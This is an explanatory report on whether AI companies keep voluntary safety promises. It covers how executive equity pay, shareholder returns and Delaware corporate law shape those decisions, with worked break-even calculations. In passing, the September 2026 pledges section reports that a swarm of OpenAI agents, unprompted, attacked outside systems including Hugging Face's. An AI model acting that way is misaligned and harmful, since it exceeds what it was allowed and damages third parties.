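# Executive pay, shareholder pressure and whether AI companies keep their safety promises

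## Safety promises, executive pay and shareholder returns: the basics

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised to test their systems for dangers, to guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, to hold them back. Most of these promises are voluntary safety commitments, which a company makes by choice and can usually change by itself. The company's executives and directors decide whether to keep them. These people often own a good deal of the company's stock, and they answer to shareholders who want a return on their money. Economists and lawyers have argued since at least the 1930s about how executives and directors behave and whom they should serve. Most of the terms used here come from their field, corporate governance.

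### Voluntary safety commitments

The simplest safety promise is a promise to test models. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The first is to "red-team" new models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out whether it could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

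A promise to delay a release costs more, because an unreleased model earns nothing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set risk thresholds for their most capable models. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The companies define the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", according to the UK government. They also judge whether their models stay below the thresholds.

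Some promises are even looser. On one Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Outsiders will find this promise hard to check because they do not know how fast the labs would otherwise have gone.

A voluntary commitment usually gives nobody the power to enforce it, unlike a contract, which the other party can sue over, or a statute, which a regulator or prosecutor can enforce. A company that lies about its safety work may still break other laws, such as those against deceiving investors. The White House scheme had no penalties and no way to monitor what companies did, a flaw identified in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Companies can also change their promises without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure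 to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, adds that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

### How a company pays its leaders

Top executives at a large company typically receive a salary, an annual bonus and equity pay, which consists of shares, or rights to shares, whose value moves with the share price. For example, a chief executive might have a salary of $1 million, a bonus of another $1 million paid only if revenue reaches the year's target, and equity in two forms.

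A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Our executive has 100,000 options to buy at $100. If the share price rises to $150, each option is worth $50. If the price falls to $60, the executive does not use them, so an option is never worth less than zero.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give the holder a share once they meet a condition, usually staying in the job. The executive has 50,000 RSUs. An RSU has some value as long as the share does, and it loses a dollar whenever the share does. *Section 229.402*, the US rule on pay disclosure, therefore classes RSUs as stock, separately from options.

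| Final share price | Salary | Bonus (target met) | Options | RSUs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $1m | $1m | $0 | $3m | $5m |
| $100 | $1m | $1m | $0 | $5m | $7m |
| $150 | $1m | $1m | $5m | $7.5m | $14.5m |

If the share price starts at $100, this executive loses $2 million when it falls by $40 and gains $7.5 million when it rises by $50. Most of the difference comes from the options.

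The table assumes that everything has vested, meaning that the promised shares or options have become the holder's own. If the RSUs vest in equal parts over four years, the executive receives 12,500 a year, and one who quits after two years forfeits 25,000. The vesting dates therefore determine which years' share prices matter to an executive.

A company can attach other conditions to executive pay. Safety-linked pay is a bonus or share award whose size depends partly on a safety target. For example, the board might make $100,000 of the $1 million bonus depend on finishing certain tests before each release. A clawback is a rule that lets the company take back pay it has already awarded.

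Outsiders can look up much about how a public company pays its executives. The investor guide *Executive compensation* points them to the proxy statement, which the company sends to shareholders before its annual vote. The statement lists three years of pay for the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers, and gives the criteria behind the awards. Shareholders also get a "say-on-pay" vote at least every three years, but it is only advisory.

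On 13 November 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the disclosure rules, proposed cutting the list of named executives, whose pay companies must disclose, to two in most cases, the chief executive and the finance chief. A well-paid head of research could then be left off the list. The current rules still apply, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises clients in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under them.

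### How shareholders earn

Shareholders make money when they sell shares for more than they paid. Someone who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $120 makes $20. Shareholders also receive payouts, which are cash the company returns to them, such as dividends. If the dividend is $3 a share, someone with 100 shares receives $300 and keeps the shares.

The other kind of payout is the buyback, in which the company buys its own shares from whoever wants to sell. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $100 each and makes a profit of $8,000 a year. It uses $20,000 of spare cash to buy back 200 shares. Someone who keeps 100 shares goes from owning 10% of the company to owning 12.5%. Profit per share rises from $8 to $10, provided the business did not need the cash. The share price will not necessarily rise, because the company also has $20,000 less.

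Payouts to shareholders can be very large next to safety budgets. In 2021 Meta bought back over $44 billion of its shares, more than its $39.3 billion profit for the year. Its board, answering critics, pointed to safety spending of $5 billion. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling (Laster, 2024), summarises the shareholder complaint that drew this contrast. The contrast is not evidence that Meta would have spent the money on safety if it had bought back fewer shares.

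### What directors do, and what the law asks of them

In a typical US company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. A group of directors called the compensation committee usually works out what to pay those executives. Colucci writes in *From Code to Compensation*, a pay consultant's memorandum, that awards to newly hired AI specialists are often large enough to need the committee's approval too. No federal agency decides whether the amounts are sensible. The SEC treats them as a business decision and regulates only how companies disclose them.

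Dual-class shares give some shareholders, usually founders, a larger share of the votes than of the equity. For example, Mark Zuckerberg holds 13.6% of Meta's equity but a majority of the votes, according to Laster's ruling.

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law matters most here. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two duties that directors owe the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts step in only for gross negligence. If directors meet both duties, the "business judgment rule" prevents judges from second-guessing their decisions, even those that turn out badly.

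The law does not strictly oblige executives to maximise profit in ordinary decisions, though they sometimes say it does. Martin Shkreli, then head of the drug company Turing, made this claim after raising the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that he was wrong, because he could have left the price alone, citing the damage a rise would do to Turing's reputation, without fearing a lawsuit. An AI company's board can likewise hold back a model for three months on the ground that an accident would drive away customers, and a court is very unlikely to interfere.

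The law is less settled on how far a board may go for the sake of outsiders alone. In *Back to Basics*, Will (2026), a judge on the Delaware court, told an audience of corporate lawyers that the interests of employees, customers or the environment "can be a means, but not an end". She argued that directors who can defend any decision by naming some group it helped are accountable to nobody. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) gives a more permissive reading, under which directors may avoid harming outsiders even if this reduces profit somewhat, so long as shareholders tolerate it. The two views seldom conflict in practice, because a board can nearly always describe caution as good for the company in the long run. Hart and Zingales note that the risk lies in saying outright that the company is not maximising value.

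The same freedom protects a board that drops a safety promise for commercial reasons. In an ordinary company, shareholders probably have no grounds to sue directors who weigh a voluntary commitment carefully and then abandon it. Companies can write other duties into their charters, and some AI companies have become public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose.

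### Two separate gaps

The agency problem is the gap between what managers gain from a decision and what shareholders gain. For example, releasing a model without its final tests might lift the share price from $100 to $110 this year, before a fault comes to light and cuts it to $80. An executive who sells 12,500 newly vested shares at $110 makes an extra $125,000 by skipping the tests, while shareholders who keep their shares lose $20 on each. A manager can also hurt shareholders by being too cautious, such as by shelving a good product for fear of personal blame and describing the decision as prudent.

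An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a company and so does not enter its profits. Laster's example is a factory that can choose between a cheap process and a costlier one that pollutes less. If it picks the cheap one, the owners keep all of the extra profit, while the harm spreads over the whole neighbourhood. A lab that publishes a better way of testing models creates an external benefit, because its rivals can use the method for free. Each lab therefore has a reason to do less of that work than would be good for everyone.

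Equity pay is the standard remedy for the agency problem, but it does little about externalities and may make them worse. This issue was central to the Meta case, in which the shareholder James McRitchie argued that Meta's large share awards pushed executives to raise the company's value at society's expense. He added that most of Meta's investors hold shares across the whole economy and so bear part of the damage. Laster dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and that by this standard the defendants' large shareholdings aligned their interests with their duties. He said governments should regulate externalities, and that if a state tried to do so through company law, companies would incorporate elsewhere.

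Staff and suppliers can hold equity in AI companies, as executives do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that these staff and suppliers also push the companies towards profit, and treats their influence as a bigger threat than that of ordinary shareholders.

Safety promises don't conflict with executive pay or shareholder returns in every decision. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after listing its shares, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One price move at one newly listed company proves little about whether investors would accept a longer delay, but it does count against the idea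 that they punish every delay.

### What a company is for

The economist Milton Friedman thought a company's leaders should not try to close the second gap. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is the owners' employee and owes them what they generally want, which is as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money. This is in effect a tax, levied by someone who is unelected and has no special knowledge of the problem. People who found the problem too urgent to wait for politics, he argued, had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way without them.

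His position is more compatible with safety efforts than its reputation suggests. He accepted spending that benefits the company in the long run, and he accepted that owners may set up an organisation, such as a hospital, with an aim other than profit. He also ruled out "deception or fraud", which seems to cover a safety promise that a company never meant to keep.

Hart and Zingales agree that companies should serve their shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than money. People who pay extra for an electric car because they worry about the climate might want the companies they own to show the same concern. Friedman would reply that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity, but say his argument fails when the profit and the harm come from the same act and the harm is expensive or impossible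 to undo. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Giving shareholders the profit to spend on gun control may do less good than not selling the magazines. Similar cases arise in AI. For example, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies.

They put the choice in figures. A company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. The dirty option is better for shareholders by $50 and worse for society as a whole by $10. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by others. That shareholder votes for the clean option if

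100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means a λ above 5/6. Few people are that selfless. But the bar falls as the damage grows: at $600 of damage, any λ above 1/12 is enough. For very large harms, then, shareholders with only a mild concern for strangers would vote for caution, if anyone asked them. Hart and Zingales want companies to ask, through shareholder votes on broad policy. In a later paper, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, they point out that some shareholders already press companies for environmental and social measures that may lower market value, which is hard to explain if money is all they want.

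The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. Managers could pass off self-interest as ethics. Shareholders may disagree so much about right and wrong that market value is the only workable common goal. The scheme also gives no vote to the people harmed, who still depend on shareholders' conscience.

Competition makes the choice harder still. If one company chooses the clean method and a rival does not, the rival may take the whole market and do more damage than the first company would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. An AI company faces this question whenever it considers holding back a model that a competitor is about to match.

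## Checking what a company promised and whether it kept its word

Safety promises often sound firmer than they are. "We test our models thoroughly before release" could mean a month's work by outside specialists or an afternoon's work by two engineers. Anyone checking a promise should first find the exact sentence, note its date and save a copy, because companies edit their web pages. The next step is to ask five questions about how much the sentence commits the company to.

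| Question | Answer that nobody can check | Answer that somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| What will the company do? | Test thoroughly | Give two outside teams four weeks each to look for help with biological weapons |
| What triggers the promise? | A "powerful" model | Any model trained with more computing power than the company's last release |
| Who can grant exceptions or rewrite it? | Not stated | Only the full board, which publishes its reasons within a week |
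| What does keeping it cost? | Not stated | Up to four weeks of income from the new model |
| Who can verify it? | The company | The outside teams, who can publish without the company's consent |

The conditions under which a promise applies can matter more than its content. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company in second place could release its best model yet without the commitments applying. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The commitments also lapse once regulation covers the same issues.

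The cost of a promise depends on when one measures it. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $300 million a month and promises to delay release by a month if tests reveal a serious danger. If it puts the chance of this at 10%, the expected cost when it signs is about $30 million. If the danger appears, the cost rises to as much as $300 million, less any spending that customers only postpone. Years of compliance before that point are weak evidence of what the company will do once it has to delay a release.

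Verification depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can check whether a company published a test report, but checking how well it guards a model's weights requires access to its systems.

### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models, and applied each question to all 16 signatories. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

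OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest with 13.3%. The average was 53%.

Companies published the least evidence on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because it records Palantir once at 0% and once at 100%. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Red-teaming, the first commitment on the list, averaged 35%, and six companies had published no adequate evidence of doing it. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote the models.

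A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. High scores can also mislead. Eight companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Those marks were worth 4 of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Every question counts equally, so joining an industry forum earns as much as running a programme to catch insider threats.

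The study also has no baseline. Some companies were probably red-teaming before they signed, so the scores cannot show how much of what the companies did was due to the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, and that companies publish a report after, say, six months on what they did for each one. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Critics can test the claims on such a page, though it is still the company's own account.

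### Promises that companies dropped, missed or rewrote

The scores show who published evidence, mostly of fairly cheap activities. Promises that became expensive or inconvenient are a harder test.

Google dropped one of the clearest promises. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead in AI. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

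An outsider could have checked Google's old pledge, since a contract to build a weapon would have broken it. The new wording leaves far more to Google's judgement. Google did not necessarily break its pledge, because a company that withdraws a promise before acting against it has changed the promise. A fair record separates changed promises from broken ones, but a change can matter just as much to the people the promise protected.

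Late safety reports are harder to judge. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready by then. It missed its own new deadline in May without comment and published the final version in August.

The Seoul text was much looser about individual models. Companies promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information, but the text set no deadline for a report on each new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google answered that it was honouring them. OpenAI published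 no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies disputed whether a report was due, Google over what counts as a release and OpenAI over what counts as a frontier model. A promise to publish the report on the day the first customer gets access would have left much less room for dispute.

Anthropic rewrote a promise that could have cost it far more. In 2023 it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the standards it had set for them. In 2024 it added that it might lower those standards if a rival was about to develop an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time* magazine, the company would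 now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's reasons were that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest standards alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

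A harsher response came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the Center counted more than 1,000 of them within a week. That number shows how widely people share the criticism, but not whether a unilateral pause would have made the world safer.

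Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay, which showed it was willing to pause without a promise requiring it to. But the delay does not restore the old commitment, because outsiders still cannot tell what would oblige Anthropic to pause next time.

### The pledges of September and October 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for "pacing", by which he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

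The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first. Under that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The second step, common safety standards and limits on speed, needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and some of it needs government help because competition law restricts such agreements. The third step needs agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

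In a passage of the essay that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei also says that if democracies slow down alone, they should not slow by more than the lead US companies have over their Chinese rivals. Outsiders cannot measure it precisely, so a company could nearly always argue that the lead had run out.

The heads of the other three labs responded within hours, in much less detail.

| Company | What it offered to do regardless of rivals | What it left conditional or undefined |
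|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | Speed limits depend on other companies and governments, and a wider slowdown depends on China |
| OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators, and work on safety without waiting for a law | Development "slower than it otherwise could be", by no stated amount |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed work |
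| xAI | Nothing specific | Musk wrote "Dario is right" |

The companies promised unconditionally to bring in evaluators, which costs little compared with months of lost progress and is easier to check, since anyone can ask whether the evaluators have arrived. Slowing down could lose a company its place in the market, and Anthropic, the only company to set out terms for it, wanted others to slow down too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not make slowing down depend on rivals, but he gave no figure to check it against.

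Sceptics criticised this gap on several grounds. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the proposal was otherwise a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that outside audits would stay under company control until the companies settled and published the measures they were committing to.

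A formal pact followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Its text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

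- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

The accord is firmer than the September statements because none of these layers depends on what rivals do, but they don't limit how fast a company develops its models. The accord also scores poorly on the five questions. Companies can read "robust" controls and "independent" auditors in many ways, and nothing happens to a company that ignores the text, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu's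 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer may not be enough, because an internal team can find a problem and still be overruled. In this case, the public learned of it from leaked emails. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and an end to the developers' race, whose consequences fall on the public.

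Altman contrasted OpenAI's view with Anthropic's in an October interview covered in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI’s ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the world should accept "some bad things" in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic risks. His statement does not specify who decides whether a risk is catastrophic, or what OpenAI would do if it found one. The company had been more concrete in August, when it backed a California law on safety reporting and asked for the law to also cover monitoring during development.

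*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. This is the clearest sign that a lab was carrying out its September promise, though its value depends on what the evaluators may see and publish. The same essay describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping would be a large sacrifice, but the promise has almost no trigger, since it depends on what the company believes and specifies no test result that would change its mind.

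Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A company that had no choice deserves less credit or blame for its decision.

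### Why a broken promise does not reveal its cause

Executives may have put their shares ahead of safety, but the record doesn't prove it. The companies gave other reasons. Google cited international competition, and Anthropic cited rivals, politics and unclear test results. Companies have an obvious motive to prefer such explanations, but the explanations could still be true. Each possible cause should leave a different pattern.

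| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Executive pay | Companies facing the same rivals behave differently according to what their leaders stand to gain, and promises weaken shortly before shares vest or bonuses fall due |
| Shareholder pressure | Promises weaken after investors complain or before the company raises money, and companies whose investors have few votes hold out longer |
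| Competition | Promises weaken after a rival pulls ahead, whatever the pay and ownership, and recover once rivals accept the same rule |
| Politics | Companies under the same government move together after an election or an official demand |
| New evidence | The company publishes the evidence, experts with no stake in the result agree, and it also tightens promises when the evidence points that way |

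Google already paid its executives largely in shares when it made the weapons pledge in 2018, so equity pay alone cannot explain why it dropped the pledge in 2025. Something else must have changed, such as the political climate, the strength of rivals or the value of military contracts. Anthropic's case is less clear because, between 2023 and 2026, the company and its leaders' shares became far more valuable just as competition grew and the US government turned against regulation.

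New evidence is a better explanation for the September statements than for the February change. Amodei pointed to a specific incident that outsiders had investigated, and the conclusion appeared to go against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest. In February, the company argued partly from a lack of clear evidence, which a cautious company could have taken as a reason to keep the promise.

Competition and pay also overlap as causes. A rival's success matters to executives partly because it lowers the value of their own shares, so competition may lead them to break promises by threatening their pay. The most useful comparison therefore holds competition fixed. Suppose two labs have promised to wait for outside tests, and a rival releases a better model in March. One lab's executives have a large block of shares vesting in April, and the other's have none vesting until the following year.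 If only the first lab skips the tests, pay becomes a credible explanation. If both skip them, competition is the more likely explanation, although both sets of executives might still have kept their promise if they had owned no shares.

Nobody can yet run that comparison properly. There are only a few leading labs, nearly all of them pay their leaders and staff in equity, and they react to one another, so their decisions are not independent. Two or three cases could easily fit a pattern by chance. Internal records would help more than another count of broken promises. Board minutes could show whether directors discussed the share price, a competitor's release or a test result before they changed a policy, and drafts could show whether the company came up with its public explanation before or after it made the decision.

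## Working out what executives gain or lose by keeping a promise

Outsiders rarely learn why a board weakened a promise, but they can often estimate how much the company's executives stood to gain. To do this, they need to work out how much money the person deciding would lose by keeping the promise and how much that person would lose if there were an accident. For most leaders of large companies, both amounts depend mainly on the shares they already own, which the best-known pay figures leave out.

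### Reading a pay table

US companies publish several figures for the same executive's pay. The "total" in the main pay table adds up the year's salary, bonus, perks and new share awards, valued on the day the board granted them. A second figure, "compensation actually paid", also counts changes in the value of awards that have not vested. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made $10.9 million in 2025 by the first measure, including $8.8 million for personal security, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. By the second measure he made $213.9 million, which includes gains on shares he had not yet received.

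The ownership table lists the shares that each director and top executive holds, so it can be used to estimate what a fall in the share price would cost them, which neither figure shows. These holdings can be worth much more than a year's pay. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) found that the median bank chief held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay at the end of 2006.

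A reader can estimate an executive's exposure by multiplying the shares in the ownership table by the current share price, then adding the value of any unvested RSUs. The table already includes options and RSUs that vest within 60 days, so these should not be counted twice. Options count only for the amount by which the share price exceeds the exercise price, the fixed price at which the holder can buy. The estimate should also include when each award vests and on what conditions.

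The pay tables can omit people who matter for safety. Gerut (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Anthropic's tables cover only two of its seven founders, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei. The tables leave out the chief science officer and the chief compute officer.

### What a delay costs, and whom

Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, with a billion shares at $100 each. Its chief executive owns five million of them, worth $500 million. She has promised to hold back a new model until outsiders finish testing it, and the delay would cut the share price by 3%. An accident with the model would halve the share price and do $450 billion of harm to people outside the company.

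The delay costs her $15 million, and the accident would cost her $250 million. Suppose the extra tests reduce the chance of an accident by d. She then avoids an expected loss of $250 million × d, so the delay pays for her only if

250d > 15,

which means that d must be above 0.06, or 6 percentage points. This is her break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the chance of an accident at which a costly safety measure pays for the person deciding. In general:

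break-even risk reduction = cost of the safety measure to the decider ÷ cost of the accident to the decider

The formula works for groups too. "The public" here means shareholders and outsiders together.

| | Cost of the delay | Cost of the accident | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $15m | $250m | 6 points |
| All shareholders | $3bn | $50bn | 6 points |
| The public | $3bn | $500bn | 0.6 points |

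Suppose the tests would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. That reduction is worth $10 billion to the public, more than three times the cost of the delay. It is worth only $5 million to the chief executive, and the delay would cost her $15 million. If the chance of an accident is below 6% to begin with, she loses by delaying, even if the tests would remove the danger completely.

Her break-even is the same as the shareholders', so this company has no agency problem, and the whole gap between 6 points and 0.6 is due to an externality. Giving her more shares would not close the gap. With $1 billion in shares, she would lose $30 million from the delay and $500 million from the accident, so her break-even would still be 6 points. Even if the accident destroyed the company, her break-even would fall only to 3 points, because she cannot lose more than the $500 million she has, while the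 harm to outsiders has no such limit.

Different assumptions would change these answers. The public's break-even of 0.6 points leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If they lost $2 billion, the break-even would rise to 1 point. But some of the shareholders' $3 billion might be profit that goes to rivals, which is no loss to society as a whole. Leaving that part out would lower the public's break-even.

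The chief executive could also lose her job and reputation. If an accident would end her career, and she values her career at $50 million, the accident costs her $300 million and her break-even falls to 5 points. If instead the delay threatens her job, with a 10% chance that the board fires her, the delay costs her $20 million and her break-even rises to 8 points. The delay may not lower the share price at all. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week training delay, and an executive who can expect that reaction gains by waiting, however small the danger.

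Her conscience could matter more than any of this. Hart and Zingales's λ works for executives as well as shareholders. Suppose she counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as half a cent of loss to herself, a λ of 0.005. The $450 billion then weighs on her like a personal loss of $2.25 billion, and her break-even in millions of dollars is

15 ÷ (250 + 2,250) = 0.006,

or 0.6 points, the same as the public's. This works only if she believes the estimate of the harm, and the $15 million gives her a reason to doubt it.

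### How options change the sum

Suppose the board had paid her in options instead. She holds 25 million options to buy shares at $80. With the share price at $100, each option is worth $20, so she again has $500 million. (A real option is worth somewhat more if it has years left to run.) The delay lowers the share price to $97 and costs her $3 an option, or $75 million. The accident lowers it to $50, which makes her options worthless and costs her all $500 million.

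| What she holds | Cost of the delay to her | Cost of the accident to her | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m in shares | $15m | $250m | 6 points |
| $250m in shares, $250m in options | $45m | $375m | 12 points |
| $500m in options | $75m | $500m | 15 points |

Her options cover five times as many shares as she owned before, so the delay costs her five times as much. The accident costs her only twice as much, because her losses stop once the share price drops below $80. A worse accident widens the difference. If it cut the price to $20, an executive with only shares would break even at 3.75 points, while one with only options would still need 15.

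Here the company does have an agency problem, and the board can fix it by replacing the options with shares. That would lower her break-even from 15 points to 6, which is still ten times the public's.

The exercise price makes a large difference. An option to buy at $10 would still be worth using after the accident, so its break-even is 6 points, the same as a share's. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that options with exercise prices well below the share price create much the same incentives as ordinary shares. They add that a large shareholding dilutes the effect of an executive's options.

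Some boards grant awards that pay nothing unless the company's market value reaches a target. Suppose our chief executive will receive shares worth $400 million if the company reaches $150 billion, and the chance of that is 25%. The award is worth $100 million to her on average. A delay that cuts the chance to 20% would cost her $20 million of that, and an accident that puts the target out of reach would cost her all $100 million. Counting this award alone, she breaks even if the delay lowers the chance of such an accident by 20 percentage points.

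### What the leaders of AI companies stand to lose

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from the company's filing that each founder holds between 232 million and 244 million shares, about 1.4% of Anthropic. At the $2 trillion valuation that press reports suggested before Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei's stake would be worth $28.4 billion, and a 3% fall in the share price would cost him about $850 million. His reported pay for 2025 was $18 million, less than he would gain from a 0.1% rise in the price.

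Options make up less than 1% of that stake, so his break-even should be close to an ordinary shareholder's. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but this reduces what they would lose from a delay and from an accident by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Because the founders' stakes are so similar, none of them would enter a debate about a delay with much less to lose than the others.

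In 2026 Anthropic gave each of the two Amodeis about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million more RSUs, which Gerut values at $505 million at the same $2 trillion company valuation. The RSUs pay out in quarterly instalments over several years after the listing, as long as the holder stays at the company. Reports of these awards mention conditions about staying and the listing, but none about safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and the board could have tied some of the shares to that aim.

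SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, paid him $54,080 in 2025. In the months before it listed in June 2026, it also granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, which Gerut estimates could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Both awards depend on SpaceX's market value, and one also requires data centres in space. The other also requires a human colony on Mars, and KSL puts its targets at a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million colonists. Neither Gerut nor KSL mentions a safety condition.

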